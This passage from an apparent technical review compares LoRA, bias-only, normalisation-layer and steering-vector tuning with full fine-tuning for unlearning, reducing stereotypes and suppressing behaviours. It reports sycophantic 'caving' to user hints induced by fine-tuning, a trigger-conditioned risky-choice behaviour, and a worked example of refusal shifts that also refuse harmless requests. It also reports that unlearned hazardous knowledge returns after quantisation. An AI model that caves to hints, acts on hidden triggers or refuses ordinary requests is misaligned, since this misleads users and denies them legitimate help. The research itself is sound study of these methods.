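During training, a second term in the loss penalises overlap between the update and the main retain directions. If the columns of $P$ are those directions, the term is $\lVert B^{\top}P\rVert^2$, which is zero when LoRA's output is perpendicular to all of them. The term restricts the directions in which the update changes the output, but not which inputs it responds to. The update can therefore still act on a question about a neighbouring fact, using directions that retained material uses little.

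Xiao and colleagues compared versions of LoRA only at checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. This makes the comparison fairer than most. One of their forget losses was the inverted hinge loss, which for a token $y$ is

$$1 + p_y - \max_{v \neq y} p_v.$$

This loss lies between 0 and 2, so it has a floor, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. On Llama 2 7B with 10% of TOFU to forget, ordinary LoRA with this loss had a forget quality of about $10^{-16.6}$, hardly better than the original model. The guided version reached $10^{-1.1}$, or about 0.08, so the usual 5% test could not distinguish it from a model trained without the authors to be forgotten. With 5% to forget, the guided version reached only $10^{-5.4}$.

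Another test used multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security knowledge that could be misused. The original model, Zephyr 7B, averaged 54.6% correct. LoRA with ordinary gradient ascent and a retain term reduced this to 47.7%, and the guided version reduced it to 35.1%. Guessing would give about 25% if there are four options. The guided start alone gave 39.9% and the extra loss term alone gave 40.4%, so both parts helped.

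These results show how much LoRA's performance depends on the directions it uses, but they do not show that LoRA beats full tuning, because the experiments did not include full tuning. Xiao and colleagues justify leaving it out by citing earlier work in which LoRA matched or surpassed full tuning. Penalising changes along the retain directions might also improve full tuning.

### Are the facts gone?

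In the experiments on real people and places, many of the facts were clearly still in the model after both full tuning and LoRA. After full tuning with NPO on text, the model correctly answered 49.8% of direct questions, 55.6% of reworded questions and 71.0% of questions in which a picture replaced the name. With LoRA, the figures were 62.0%, 63.5% and 75.4%. Full tuning suppressed more in every case, but training on text did little to suppress answers to questions with pictures.

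TOFU may make removal look easier than it is. A model learns about TOFU's invented authors in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a real person may appear in thousands of its pretraining documents. A method that works on TOFU could therefore fail on facts learned in pretraining.

Suppressed knowledge can also return when a developer compresses the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often four, and so rounds it to one of a small number of values. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart, an original weight of 0.021 and a tuned weight of 0.023 both become 0.02, which erases the effect of unlearning on that weight. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models trained with a loss term to protect other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantisation, this rose to 83%.

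LoRA may preserve neighbouring knowledge better. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full tuning on forgetting the text of books. With NPO and a retain term, quantisation lowered the score for retained knowledge from 59.7 to 58.1 for the LoRA model and from 60.1 to 50.2 for the fully tuned one. The LoRA model's forgetting hardly changed. But with gradient ascent, the retained score fell from 61.9 to 53.2 for LoRA and from 68.7 to 53.8 for full tuning, so LoRA lost less only because it had started lower.

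A possible explanation is that LoRA makes larger changes to the weights, which are more likely to survive rounding. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA made larger changes in most layers when they taught refusal, though this may not hold for unlearning.

LoRA does not reliably stop forgotten knowledge from returning, however. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that it can also return when the LoRA matrices themselves are rounded to four bits, and that merged models behave differently. Changing the training method can help too. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect forgetting, and reports about 15% stronger forgetting than an earlier remedy.

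Further training can also bring suppressed knowledge back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds this after suppression with full tuning, and the knowledge returned faster when the later training used LoRA than when it used full tuning. Because this comparison is between methods of later training, it does not show whether facts suppressed with LoRA would stay suppressed longer than facts suppressed with full tuning.

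### Unlearning with gains or bias terms

None of these experiments trained only normalisation gains or only bias terms, so we can't use them to rank those regimes. Garg and colleagues cite Fast-NTK, a 2024 unlearning method from a computer-vision workshop, among methods that adapt only part of a model. Even good results on image models would be weak evidence about language models, where neighbouring facts are often much closer together.

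Bias-only and normalisation-layer tuning may have difficulty removing facts about one author while keeping facts about a similar one. In a single layer, the updates for forgetting one author and retaining the other can largely cancel in a bias term. A gain's effect depends on the input, but it only rescales coordinates that both authors probably share. Later layers might still separate the two authors. A comparison with LoRA on TOFU, at equal forgetting and with LoRA reduced to the same number of parameters, would show whether they do.

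## How few parameters suffice to reduce stereotypes and toxic language?

In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, training only the normalisation layers (0.03% of the parameters) reduces stereotypes about as much as full tuning does, but neither method reduces them by much. A later study found that low-rank LoRA left most of a model's toxic language in place. Most of this evidence comes from models that are now obsolete.

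### What counts as a smaller stereotype?

Training against a stereotype aims to balance two probabilities. In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence beginning "The lifeguard laughed because". Llama 2 7B gives "he" a probability of 26.1% as the next word and "she" 12.3%. Setting both to 19.2% requires a KL divergence of only 0.025. A stronger stereotype needs a larger change. After "The nurse smiled because", another model gives "she" 53% and "he" 2%, and balancing them requires a divergence of about 0.3. Both divergences are far below the 1.76 needed to lower an unwanted answer from 90% to 10%. Each prompt therefore needs a fairly small change, but that change has to carry over to hundreds of professions and groups.

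Most of the studies below use StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three ways to complete a sentence. "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", for instance, can take "soft", "determined" or "fish". The stereotype score $S$ is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped completion more probable than the opposite one, so the ideal is 50. The language score $L$ is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one. A combined score rewards both:

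$$\text{ICAT} = L \cdot \frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}.$$

A perfect model scores 100, and one that chooses at random scores 50.

The stereotype score records which completion is more probable, but not by how much. If training changes the odds from 95:5 to 55:45, the score stays the same, but a change from 51:49 to 49:51 improves it. A weak update could therefore look effective by reversing close cases. Qin and colleagues instead average the absolute gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". This measures the size of the stereotype, but a model that never used either pronoun would get a perfect score.

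### Training GPT-2's normalisation layers

*Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Gira, Zhang and Lee, 2022) reports the most direct test of normalisation-layer tuning on a suppression task. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on 3,680 sentences from two datasets. WinoBias shows men and women equally often in each profession, and CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. The training data included both sentences of each pair. The loss was the ordinary one for predicting text, with no term for stereotypes.

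Gira and colleagues first unfroze LayerNorm, then also unfroze the position embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the text), the word embeddings (the starting vector for each token), and finally two new linear layers at the input and output. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Trained parameters | Share of model | Stereotype score, all | Gender | Race | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
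| None (original GPT-2) | 0% | 61.9 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 91.1 |
| LayerNorm | 0.03% | 61.2 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 92.3 |
| LayerNorm and position embeddings | 0.66% | 61.0 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 92.3 |
| The same plus word embeddings | 31.7% | 60.9 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 90.2 |
| The same plus new input and output layers | 32.3% | 60.9 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 90.8 |
| Full tuning | 100% | 61.4 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 91.2 |

LayerNorm tuning lowered the overall stereotype score by 0.7 points and full tuning lowered it by 0.5. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 for both, so the two methods performed about equally. Both effects were small, since even a drop of 0.7 covers only 6% of the distance to 50.

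On gender, LayerNorm tuning covered about a fifth of the distance and full tuning about a tenth. This difference is roughly three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to the random seeds. Gira and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate for each version, 0.003 for LayerNorm and 0.0002 for full tuning, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But they chose settings by how well the model predicted held-out sentences rather than by how much stereotyping fell.

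Full tuning predicted the test sentences best, with a loss of 3.06 against 3.32 for LayerNorm tuning, but it reduced gender stereotypes less. Most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the group it mentions, so a model can lower its average loss considerably by learning the dataset's style. A loss that directly compares the two sentences in each pair might have produced a different ranking.

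GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms, each of width 768, have 38,400 parameters in total. Half are gains and half are offsets, which Llama's normalisation layers lack. It is unclear how much of the effect would have come from tuning the gains alone. Since offsets count as bias terms, the result is also partial evidence for bias-only tuning, which nobody seems to have tested separately on this task.

Gira and colleagues take the higher language score as a sign that tuning few parameters prevents forgetting, though they also suspect the score rose because the training sentences resemble StereoSet's. Their sample texts may show a side effect that the score doesn't measure. Given the start of a sentence about Bibles, the model with tuned LayerNorm and position embeddings went on to mention a white woman in a black veil. Training a model on thousands of sentences about social groups may make it bring up those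 groups unprompted, but three samples per prompt are too few to establish this.

### Adapters and trained prompts

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, came closer to matching parameter counts, but not with the four regimes compared here. They tested full tuning and three other methods on BERT and GPT-2:

- Adapters, here inserted after the MLP in each block, pass the vector through two thin matrices as LoRA does, but with a non-linear function in between.
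- Prefix tuning adds trained key and value vectors to the attention in every block.
- Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the input, as if they were extra words.

For gender, the adapters had 304,320 parameters and the prefixes 294,912, a difference of 3%. Prompt tuning couldn't be matched to them because it would have needed nearly 400 vectors, which would fill most of the 512 positions BERT can process. Xie and Lukasiewicz gave it 16 vectors, the same number as in prefix tuning, for a total of only 12,288 parameters.

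The training data was Wikipedia text plus a copy of each relevant sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "He is a doctor" also appeared as "She is a doctor". The table shows the results for GPT-2, averaged over five runs. CrowS-Pairs is a second test, also with an ideal score of 50, and lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Trained parameters | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
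| Original GPT-2 | 0 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
| Full tuning | 124,439,808 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 294,912 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 12,288 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 30.6 |

Full tuning reduced stereotypes least and damaged the model most, so a weaker effect on stereotypes does not explain why the methods that tune fewer parameters did less damage here. On BERT, full tuning nearly matched the adapters on StereoSet (56.4 against 56.0) but again had higher perplexity.

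The ranking among the small methods is less clear. Adapters reduced stereotypes more than prefixes of the same size, but they raised GPT-2's perplexity more. A shorter adapter run might have matched the prefixes on both measures, or done worse. On GPT-2, prompt tuning matched prefix tuning with one twenty-fourth of the parameters, but on BERT it did not lower the CrowS-Pairs score.

Tuning few parameters did not preserve BERT's factual knowledge much better than full tuning did. On one set of factual questions, the original model placed the right answer among its top ten guesses 28.7% of the time. This fell to 21.4% after full tuning and 22.0% after adapter tuning. On another set, the score fell more after adapter tuning than after full tuning. Each result came from a single run. Some of GPT-2's scores rose, perhaps because the training text came from Wikipedia.

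The success with gender did not extend to race and religion. Xie and Lukasiewicz enlarged the adapters and prefixes by up to 24 times, to about 7 million parameters, and still got poor results. When they tried to reduce BERT's religious stereotypes, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 62.9 to 65.3 with full tuning, 68.0 with adapters and 83.1 with prompt tuning. They suspect the problem was their lists of words to swap, which were shorter than the gender list and had more ambiguous entries. That seems a better explanation than a lack of parameters, since full tuning also failed.

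A method can reduce measured bias on one benchmark and increase it on another. Adapters lowered BERT's racial stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.3 to 57.2 but raised it on StereoSet from 57.0 to 59.1. Self-Debias, which trains no parameters, did better in several of these cases. It uses the model's own predictions to identify words that fit a description of the stereotype, then lowers their probabilities during generation. It reduced BERT's racial and religious stereotype scores on both benchmarks.

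### Does a low rank preserve toxic language?

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, tested LoRA itself and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They had Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, an open model from Meta, complete sentences about gender and sexual orientation. Another model, Tulu, flagged toxic completions (insulting, demeaning or sexualised) and wrote five harmless replacements for each. The researchers then trained the first two models on the replacements, using full tuning or LoRA at ranks from 2 to 64.

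Full tuning removed most of the toxic completions. LoRA left most of them in place at low ranks, but its results approached those of full tuning as the rank rose. The pattern was similar when the prompts combined race and gender. Given the prompt "She should work as a", the rank-2 model predicted the same words as the original model with almost the same confidence.

Das and colleagues also measured the KL divergence of each tuned version of Llama 2 from the original. It grew with LoRA rank and was much larger for full tuning than for any LoRA model. A small divergence would be desirable in a study of forgetting, but here it accompanied a failure to suppress the behaviour, because a model that keeps its old probabilities on toxic prompts also keeps giving toxic answers.

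Staying close to the original model is therefore useful only on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. Das and colleagues measured the divergence in the toxicity experiment and did not test general abilities such as reasoning. Their results show that full tuning suppressed toxic language better, but not whether it did more damage to other abilities.

The learning rate, rather than the low rank, may have held LoRA back. Das and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00005 for the toxicity experiments, with one pass through the data and a single run for each model. If they also used this rate for LoRA, it was probably too low, especially in such a short run.

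There is also a way for a higher rank to help without any need for more directions. LoRA normally divides its update by the rank, but the formula in the paper omits this step. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full weight matrix at the start of training, when $B$ is zero and the entries of $A$ are random with variance $\sigma^2$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$B = -\eta\, G A^{\top}, \qquad BA = -\eta\, G A^{\top}A.$$

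The average of $A^{\top}A$ is $r\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so the average update is $-\eta\, r \sigma^2 G$, which is proportional to the rank $r$. If the code matched the formula, the first step at rank 64 would on average be 32 times as large as at rank 2, and the low-rank models might just have needed a higher learning rate. In the experiments on reasoning models, rank-1 LoRA was enough to teach refusal, which also makes it less likely that low rank is a limitation in general.

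Tulu wrote the replacement sentences and also judged the final completions, which adds some doubt because it might have given higher scores to a model that learned its style. Das and colleagues compared Tulu's judgements with their own and found that it identified harmless sentences well but missed some toxic ones whose meaning depended on context.

The paper also reports that low ranks widened gaps in accuracy between a majority and a minority group. The groups in this experiment were positive and negative statements, such as film reviews, so it provides little evidence about how a model treats people. The paper also lists identical results for OPT 1.3B on film reviews at two group balances, which may be a copying error.

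### Strong suppression with LoRA can also do damage

LoRA does not always stay close to the original model. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) used it as a baseline for their method, DAMA, on the first LLaMA 7B. They trained LoRA to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after sentences about stereotyped professions. DAMA calculates which directions in the MLP output are linked to gender and removes them from nine layers, without fine-tuning the model.

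| LLaMA 7B | Stereotype score | Combined score (ICAT) | Perplexity | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 57.2% |
| LoRA | 62.9 | 66.0 | 51.1 | 45.6% |
| DAMA | 69.3 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 56.2% |

LoRA reduced the stereotype score by 9 points, far more than in any of the GPT-2 experiments on gender, but perplexity nearly doubled. Much of this is probably due to the training signal, which rewarded a random choice of pronoun and apparently had no term for preserving other predictions, whereas DAMA's calculation penalised changes on neutral prompts. The combined score still ranks LoRA first, because a model can become much worse at predicting text and still rank "fish" below a word that fits.

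Limisiewicz and colleagues also checked whether the models still used real information about gender. A word such as "actress" should make "she" more likely, and removing that link would be a side effect. They estimated how strongly stereotypes and word meaning each influenced the choice of pronoun. LoRA reduced the influence of stereotypes by 39% and that of meaning by 18%. DAMA removed almost all the influence of stereotypes, but also 88% of the influence of meaning. By this measure LoRA was weaker but more selective, though it did more damage to the model's general abilities.

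### Reducing one stereotype can worsen others

A developer who tests only the kind of stereotype that training targeted may miss changes in other kinds. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports experiments on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each experiment targeted stereotypes about gender, profession, race or religion and measured all four.

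None of these four techniques uses full tuning, LoRA, normalisation-layer tuning or bias-only tuning. Two remove a direction from the model's activations, and another adds an instruction to the prompt. The last, BiasEdit, trains small networks to calculate a change to one layer's weights.

The combined score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. In 31.5% of the tests on other stereotypes, the score became significantly worse. Targeting race, for example, lowered the combined score for profession by 3.2 points on average. Either stronger stereotypes or poorer language can lower the combined score, so a drop does not always mean that another stereotype grew stronger. The religion test has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

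Chand and colleagues attribute the spill-over to overlapping representations. Text about religion often also mentions ethnicity, gender roles and particular professions, so a model probably doesn't store these topics separately. If this is right, fine-tuning should cause spill-over too, and the GPT-2 results suggest that it does. LayerNorm tuning reduced gender stereotypes but raised the race score by more than a point, well beyond the variation between runs. Tuning the word embeddings as well slightly improved the race score but clearly worsened the gender score.

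Both versions used the same training data, so which stereotypes decreased depended partly on which parameters were trained, although the versions also differed in learning rate and training time. The training data included sentences about race, so the race result can't be attributed purely to spill-over.

### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a test of normalisation-layer or bias-only tuning against stereotypes in a model from 2025 or 2026. Even LoRA is rarely used for this purpose, according to *PRIDE* (2025), which studies discrimination by identity in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

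Qin and colleagues trained only one block of the model and report a significant reduction in gender stereotypes with general abilities maintained. In Llama 3 8B, a block has about 218 million parameters, or 2.7% of the total, which is about 90 times the share that Gira and colleagues trained in GPT-2's LayerNorms. Qin and colleagues chose the block that most changed the direction of the model's internal vector on prompts about professions. This method may not locate gender stereotypes specifically, because a block can also change the vector for reasons unrelated to gender.

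Experiments with existing editing methods show that small updates can be too strong. These methods were designed to replace individual facts, which one of them, ROME, does through rank-1 changes to a weight matrix. On Llama 3.2 3B, four such methods raised the average gap between "he" and "she" from 0.26 to more than 0.90. In a sentence about a nurse, the probability of "he" rose from 2% to 100%. The updates replaced the original stereotype with a stronger one in the opposite direction.

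*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes an even smaller update, intended to bring out racial discrimination rather than reduce it. The idea is that if a model's internal states contain racial prejudice, a tiny change should activate it. The experiment trains 5,888 parameters on 500 pairs of mortgage applications, using rank-1 LoRA on one value matrix in a 12-billion-parameter model.

One part of the loss pushes the probability of approval towards zero for applicants with Black names. The other part, which has eight times the weight, keeps that probability at its original level for applicants with White names. Training to remove discrimination would need a similar second term to keep legitimate decisions unchanged. It would also be a hard test for bias-only tuning, since a constant shift in the probability of approval would affect both groups.

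## Is shifting or rescaling activations enough to suppress a behaviour?

A constant shift in a model's activations can partly suppress a behaviour, but in the main test on language models it worked less well than an instruction in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published scores that compare such a shift with LoRA on the same suppression task. There is even less evidence on rescaling.

Bias-only tuning shifts a layer's output, and normalisation-layer tuning rescales its input. Few researchers have tested either method on current language models, but many have studied steering vectors, which closely resemble bias terms.

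### Steering vectors and bias terms

Developers usually add a steering vector, the constant $s$, to the residual stream after some block, so that $h$ becomes $h + s$. They can compute $s$ by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another, or they can freeze all the weights and train $s$ by gradient descent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts steering and LoRA into one formula, $(W + \Delta W)z + (b + \Delta b)$, in which steering changes only $b$ and LoRA changes only $W$.

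In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that BitFit's bias terms sit inside a block, whereas a steering vector usually acts on the residual stream after the block. Let $q$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after the block, and let $f$ stand for whatever the block computes after the bias. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = q, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = J_f^{\top} q,$$

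where the matrix $J_f$ records how each output of $f$ responds to each of its inputs. The two gradients generally point in different directions, so training explores different changes. (The paper's own formula for the bias has an extra factor of $W^{\top}$, which does not follow from its definitions, but the conclusion holds without it.)

In each Llama block, a bias on the MLP's last matrix is equivalent to a steering vector, because the matrix's output is added directly to the residual stream. Bias-only tuning can therefore do anything that one trained steering vector per block can do. These biases account for 131,072 of the 1,376,256 bias terms that a developer could add to Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, a normalisation layer comes between the MLP and the residual stream, so the equivalence is not exact.

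Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, recommend intervening after the whole block rather than directly after the MLP. In one model they examined, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output, so an adapter placed directly after the MLP misses much of what fine-tuning changes. Their method trained 0.04% of the parameters and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full tuning's accuracy on average. However, their adapters can make changes that depend on the activation, whereas a bias term adds the same vector every time. In a Llama block, adding a constant vector just before the MLP's output joins the residual stream gives the same sum as adding it just after. Their result is therefore weak evidence about bias terms.

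### Suppressing concepts in Gemma

Wu and colleagues tested suppression on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They tried to suppress concepts such as "terms related to apple trees", with 500 concepts in each set for the smaller models and 100 for the larger ones. For each concept, they trained a vector on 72 pairs of answers, where each pair had one answer with the concept and one without. They used either the ordinary text-prediction loss or a preference loss they designed.

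The suppression test applied each concept's vector with a negative sign, using prompts rewritten to draw the concept out. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for absence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, so higher is better.

| Model and layer | Instruction to avoid the concept | Vector, ordinary loss | Vector, preference loss |
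|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

The instruction outperformed the vectors in every row. In the two smaller models, vectors at the earlier layer scored almost 0.3 higher than those at the later one. The two layers were tested on different lists of concepts, but the instruction did equally well on both lists, so the gap probably came from the layer rather than the concepts.

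Wu and colleagues also trained rank-4 LoRA and rank-4 ReFT, which learns a low-rank change to the activations, but they report scores for these only on adding a concept. At layer 10 of the 2B model, LoRA scored 0.798 and the vector 0.756. On the 12B model, the vector scored 1.230, well above LoRA at 0.950 and ReFT at 0.651. These scores don't show which method would suppress a concept better, because a method that is good at adding a concept may not be good at suppressing it. Wu and colleagues say that the higher-rank methods still need a full suppression test, and that a wider search for settings might improve them.

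The instruction-following and fluency scores would show whether a vector ruins the answers to these prompts, but they do not measure its effect on mathematics or on questions unrelated to the concept.

### Shifting along a direction or removing it

Refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. The success of rank-1 LoRA at teaching refusal also suggests this. A bias term can shift activations by a fixed amount along that direction, but it cannot remove the activations' component along it, because that requires a different shift for each input.

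Let $w$ be a direction along which the activations grow when some behaviour is about to occur. A developer can shift every activation by a fixed amount along $w$, or remove whatever part of the activation points that way:

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Wu and colleagues used this removal in one half of their preference loss. Suppose $w$ has length 1, and the activation along it is 3 on a toxic prompt and 0 on a neutral one. A shift of −3 gives 0 on the toxic prompt but −3 on the neutral one. Removal gives 0 on both, so the neutral prompt is unaffected.

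Without the ReLU, and with $w$ of length 1, removing the direction from a layer's output means replacing $W$ with $W - ww^{\top}W$. LoRA can learn this rank-1 update, but bias-only tuning cannot.

Teaching refusal is harder than removing a direction, because the model should move towards refusal only on harmful requests. A bias moves it towards refusal on every request. Whether the model then refuses harmless requests depends on the later layers and on how close it already was to refusing them.

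### Is a LoRA update secretly a constant shift?

Shifting or rescaling activations is nearly enough for some tasks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRA on Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model always to choose the safe option, or always the risky one, and then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk. They recorded the vector that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was shifting activations along nearly the same axis even on text unrelated to its training.

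This is not yet evidence of a constant shift, because the absolute value of a cosine does not depend on length or sign. Any rank-1 update would give exactly 1 for every pair, even if its effect were strong on one prompt and negligible on the next.

The better test is to replace the adapter with a constant vector. When Wang and colleagues extracted a fixed vector from the adapter, it matched LoRA at early layers on a task of identifying numerical functions, but its results varied more and generalised worse. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on three of the four tasks. In two of those three, however, they added the vector only at the codename of the city or function. This made the intervention selective in a way that a bias term is not, because a bias term acts on every token.

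In the fourth task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. Surprisingly, a learned fixed vector achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though it was added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the queries in later attention layers so that they pick up information from the trigger. Restoring the original queries removed the effect, which supports this explanation. A bias could presumably work the same way with a distinctive trigger, but harmful requests rarely share a single marker.

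### Adding the average change from fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to measure the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the activations and add it to the original model's activations. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this for caving, their term for choosing a wrong answer because the user has hinted at it, for example with "I think the answer is B".

One experiment compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, which other researchers had made from it by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the difference between the two models' layer 12 activations at the last token of prompts without a hint, then added this average to the base model's activations on 120 other test items.

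| Model | Caving | Correct without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | – |
| Base model with a random shift | 0.18 | – |
| Base model with the average shift | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Shifting the activations by one vector at one token position reproduced the fine-tuned model's caving and even exceeded it. On questions without a hint, however, the shifted model was right half as often as the fine-tuned model, a difference that measuring caving alone would miss.

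The base model's low score for caving is also hard to interpret. On a similar set of items in the same chat format, it answered only 3% of the questions correctly without a hint, so it was hardly answering them. The shift may mainly make the model answer multiple-choice questions as an assistant would, with caving as a consequence. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the attention heads behind caving already exist in base models.

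The shift also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Averaging over general prompts instead of multiple-choice questions gave a vector that had a cosine of 0.70 with the first one but produced caving of only 0.28. Also, 45 of the 120 test items shared their question with an item used to compute the shift, which may make the main result look somewhat stronger than it is. The experiment induces caving but does not test whether subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model would suppress it.

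An average shift fits poorly when training changes the activations by different amounts on different inputs. Suppose refusal training moves the activations by 4 on harmful requests and by 0 on harmless ones. The average over equal numbers of both is 2, which is too weak for harmful requests and unwanted for harmless ones. Averaging over harmful requests alone gives 4, which is right for them but even worse for harmless ones.

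The opposite error is also possible, since a constant may achieve much more than the average suggests. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, show this for image generators. On six models improved by reinforcement learning, adding the average change recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement. Constant vectors fitted to reproduce the tuned model's output recovered 90% to 96%. (They fitted separate vectors for early and late steps of image generation, so these are not quite single constants.)

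Meral and colleagues also compared the vectors with a LoRA update that had the same number of parameters, which is rare in this field. LoRA had no detectable advantage on the six image models. It did better when supervised training had taught a model to draw a person it did not know, a case where the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the improvement. If language models behave similarly, a shift might be enough to bring out refusals that a chat model can already produce, but less adequate for teaching something new. Results from image models are only weak evidence for this.

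The vectors also reproduced the side effects of reinforcement learning, so keeping a change constant evidently does not filter out unwanted effects. In one model, reinforcement learning reduced the images' colour intensity to 0.550 of its original level on the measure used, and the fitted vectors reduced it to 0.542. The variety of images for a single prompt fell to 0.517 of its original level with reinforcement learning and 0.522 with the vectors.

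### Constant shifts for mathematical reasoning

The fullest comparison of constant shifts with LoRA and full tuning in language models concerns mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, although the title refers to bias-only tuning. They also used reinforcement learning for rank-4 LoRA and full tuning. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K (school) and MATH (competition) problems solved when training and test problems came from the same collection.

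| Test and model | Original | Full tuning | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K**, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| **MATH**, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
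| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors achieved most of the improvement in every case. Sinii and colleagues also tested each model on the other collection, for a total of 16 comparisons. On average, the vectors scored 1.5 points below full tuning and 2.2 below LoRA, and LoRA beat them in 13 of the 16. The researchers tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full tuning's weak result for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH may reflect a poor choice of settings.

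Part of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. A model got credit only if it wrote the correct answer in a prescribed box, so the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 0.6% on school problems probably understates how many it could solve. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at the last layer alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed over half the gap to full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the untuned model about three quarters of that gain.

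Refusals also tend to begin with stock words, so a constant shift might suppress harmful answers in the same way. If the shift adds 4 to the logit of the first word of a refusal, it multiplies the odds of that word by $e^4$, or about 55. A model that originally began a refusal on 20% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones would then do so on 93% and 5%. Reaching 99% on harmful requests requires adding about 6, which raises the rate on harmless requests to 28%. The shift relies on the model's existing ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and cannot improve it, because the log-odds of refusal rise by the same amount for both.

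The last-layer vector also keeps acting after the first word. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the most probable next word was always chosen. Sinii and colleagues suspect that the vector, which is the same at every position, disturbs the later steps of the solution. Neither paper reports how the vectors affect abilities other than mathematics.

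### Bypassing a component without removing it

According to Gupta and colleagues, studies often find that fine-tuning strengthens, wraps or bypasses mechanisms the model already has. The work they cite includes a case study by Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) of DPO applied to toxic language.

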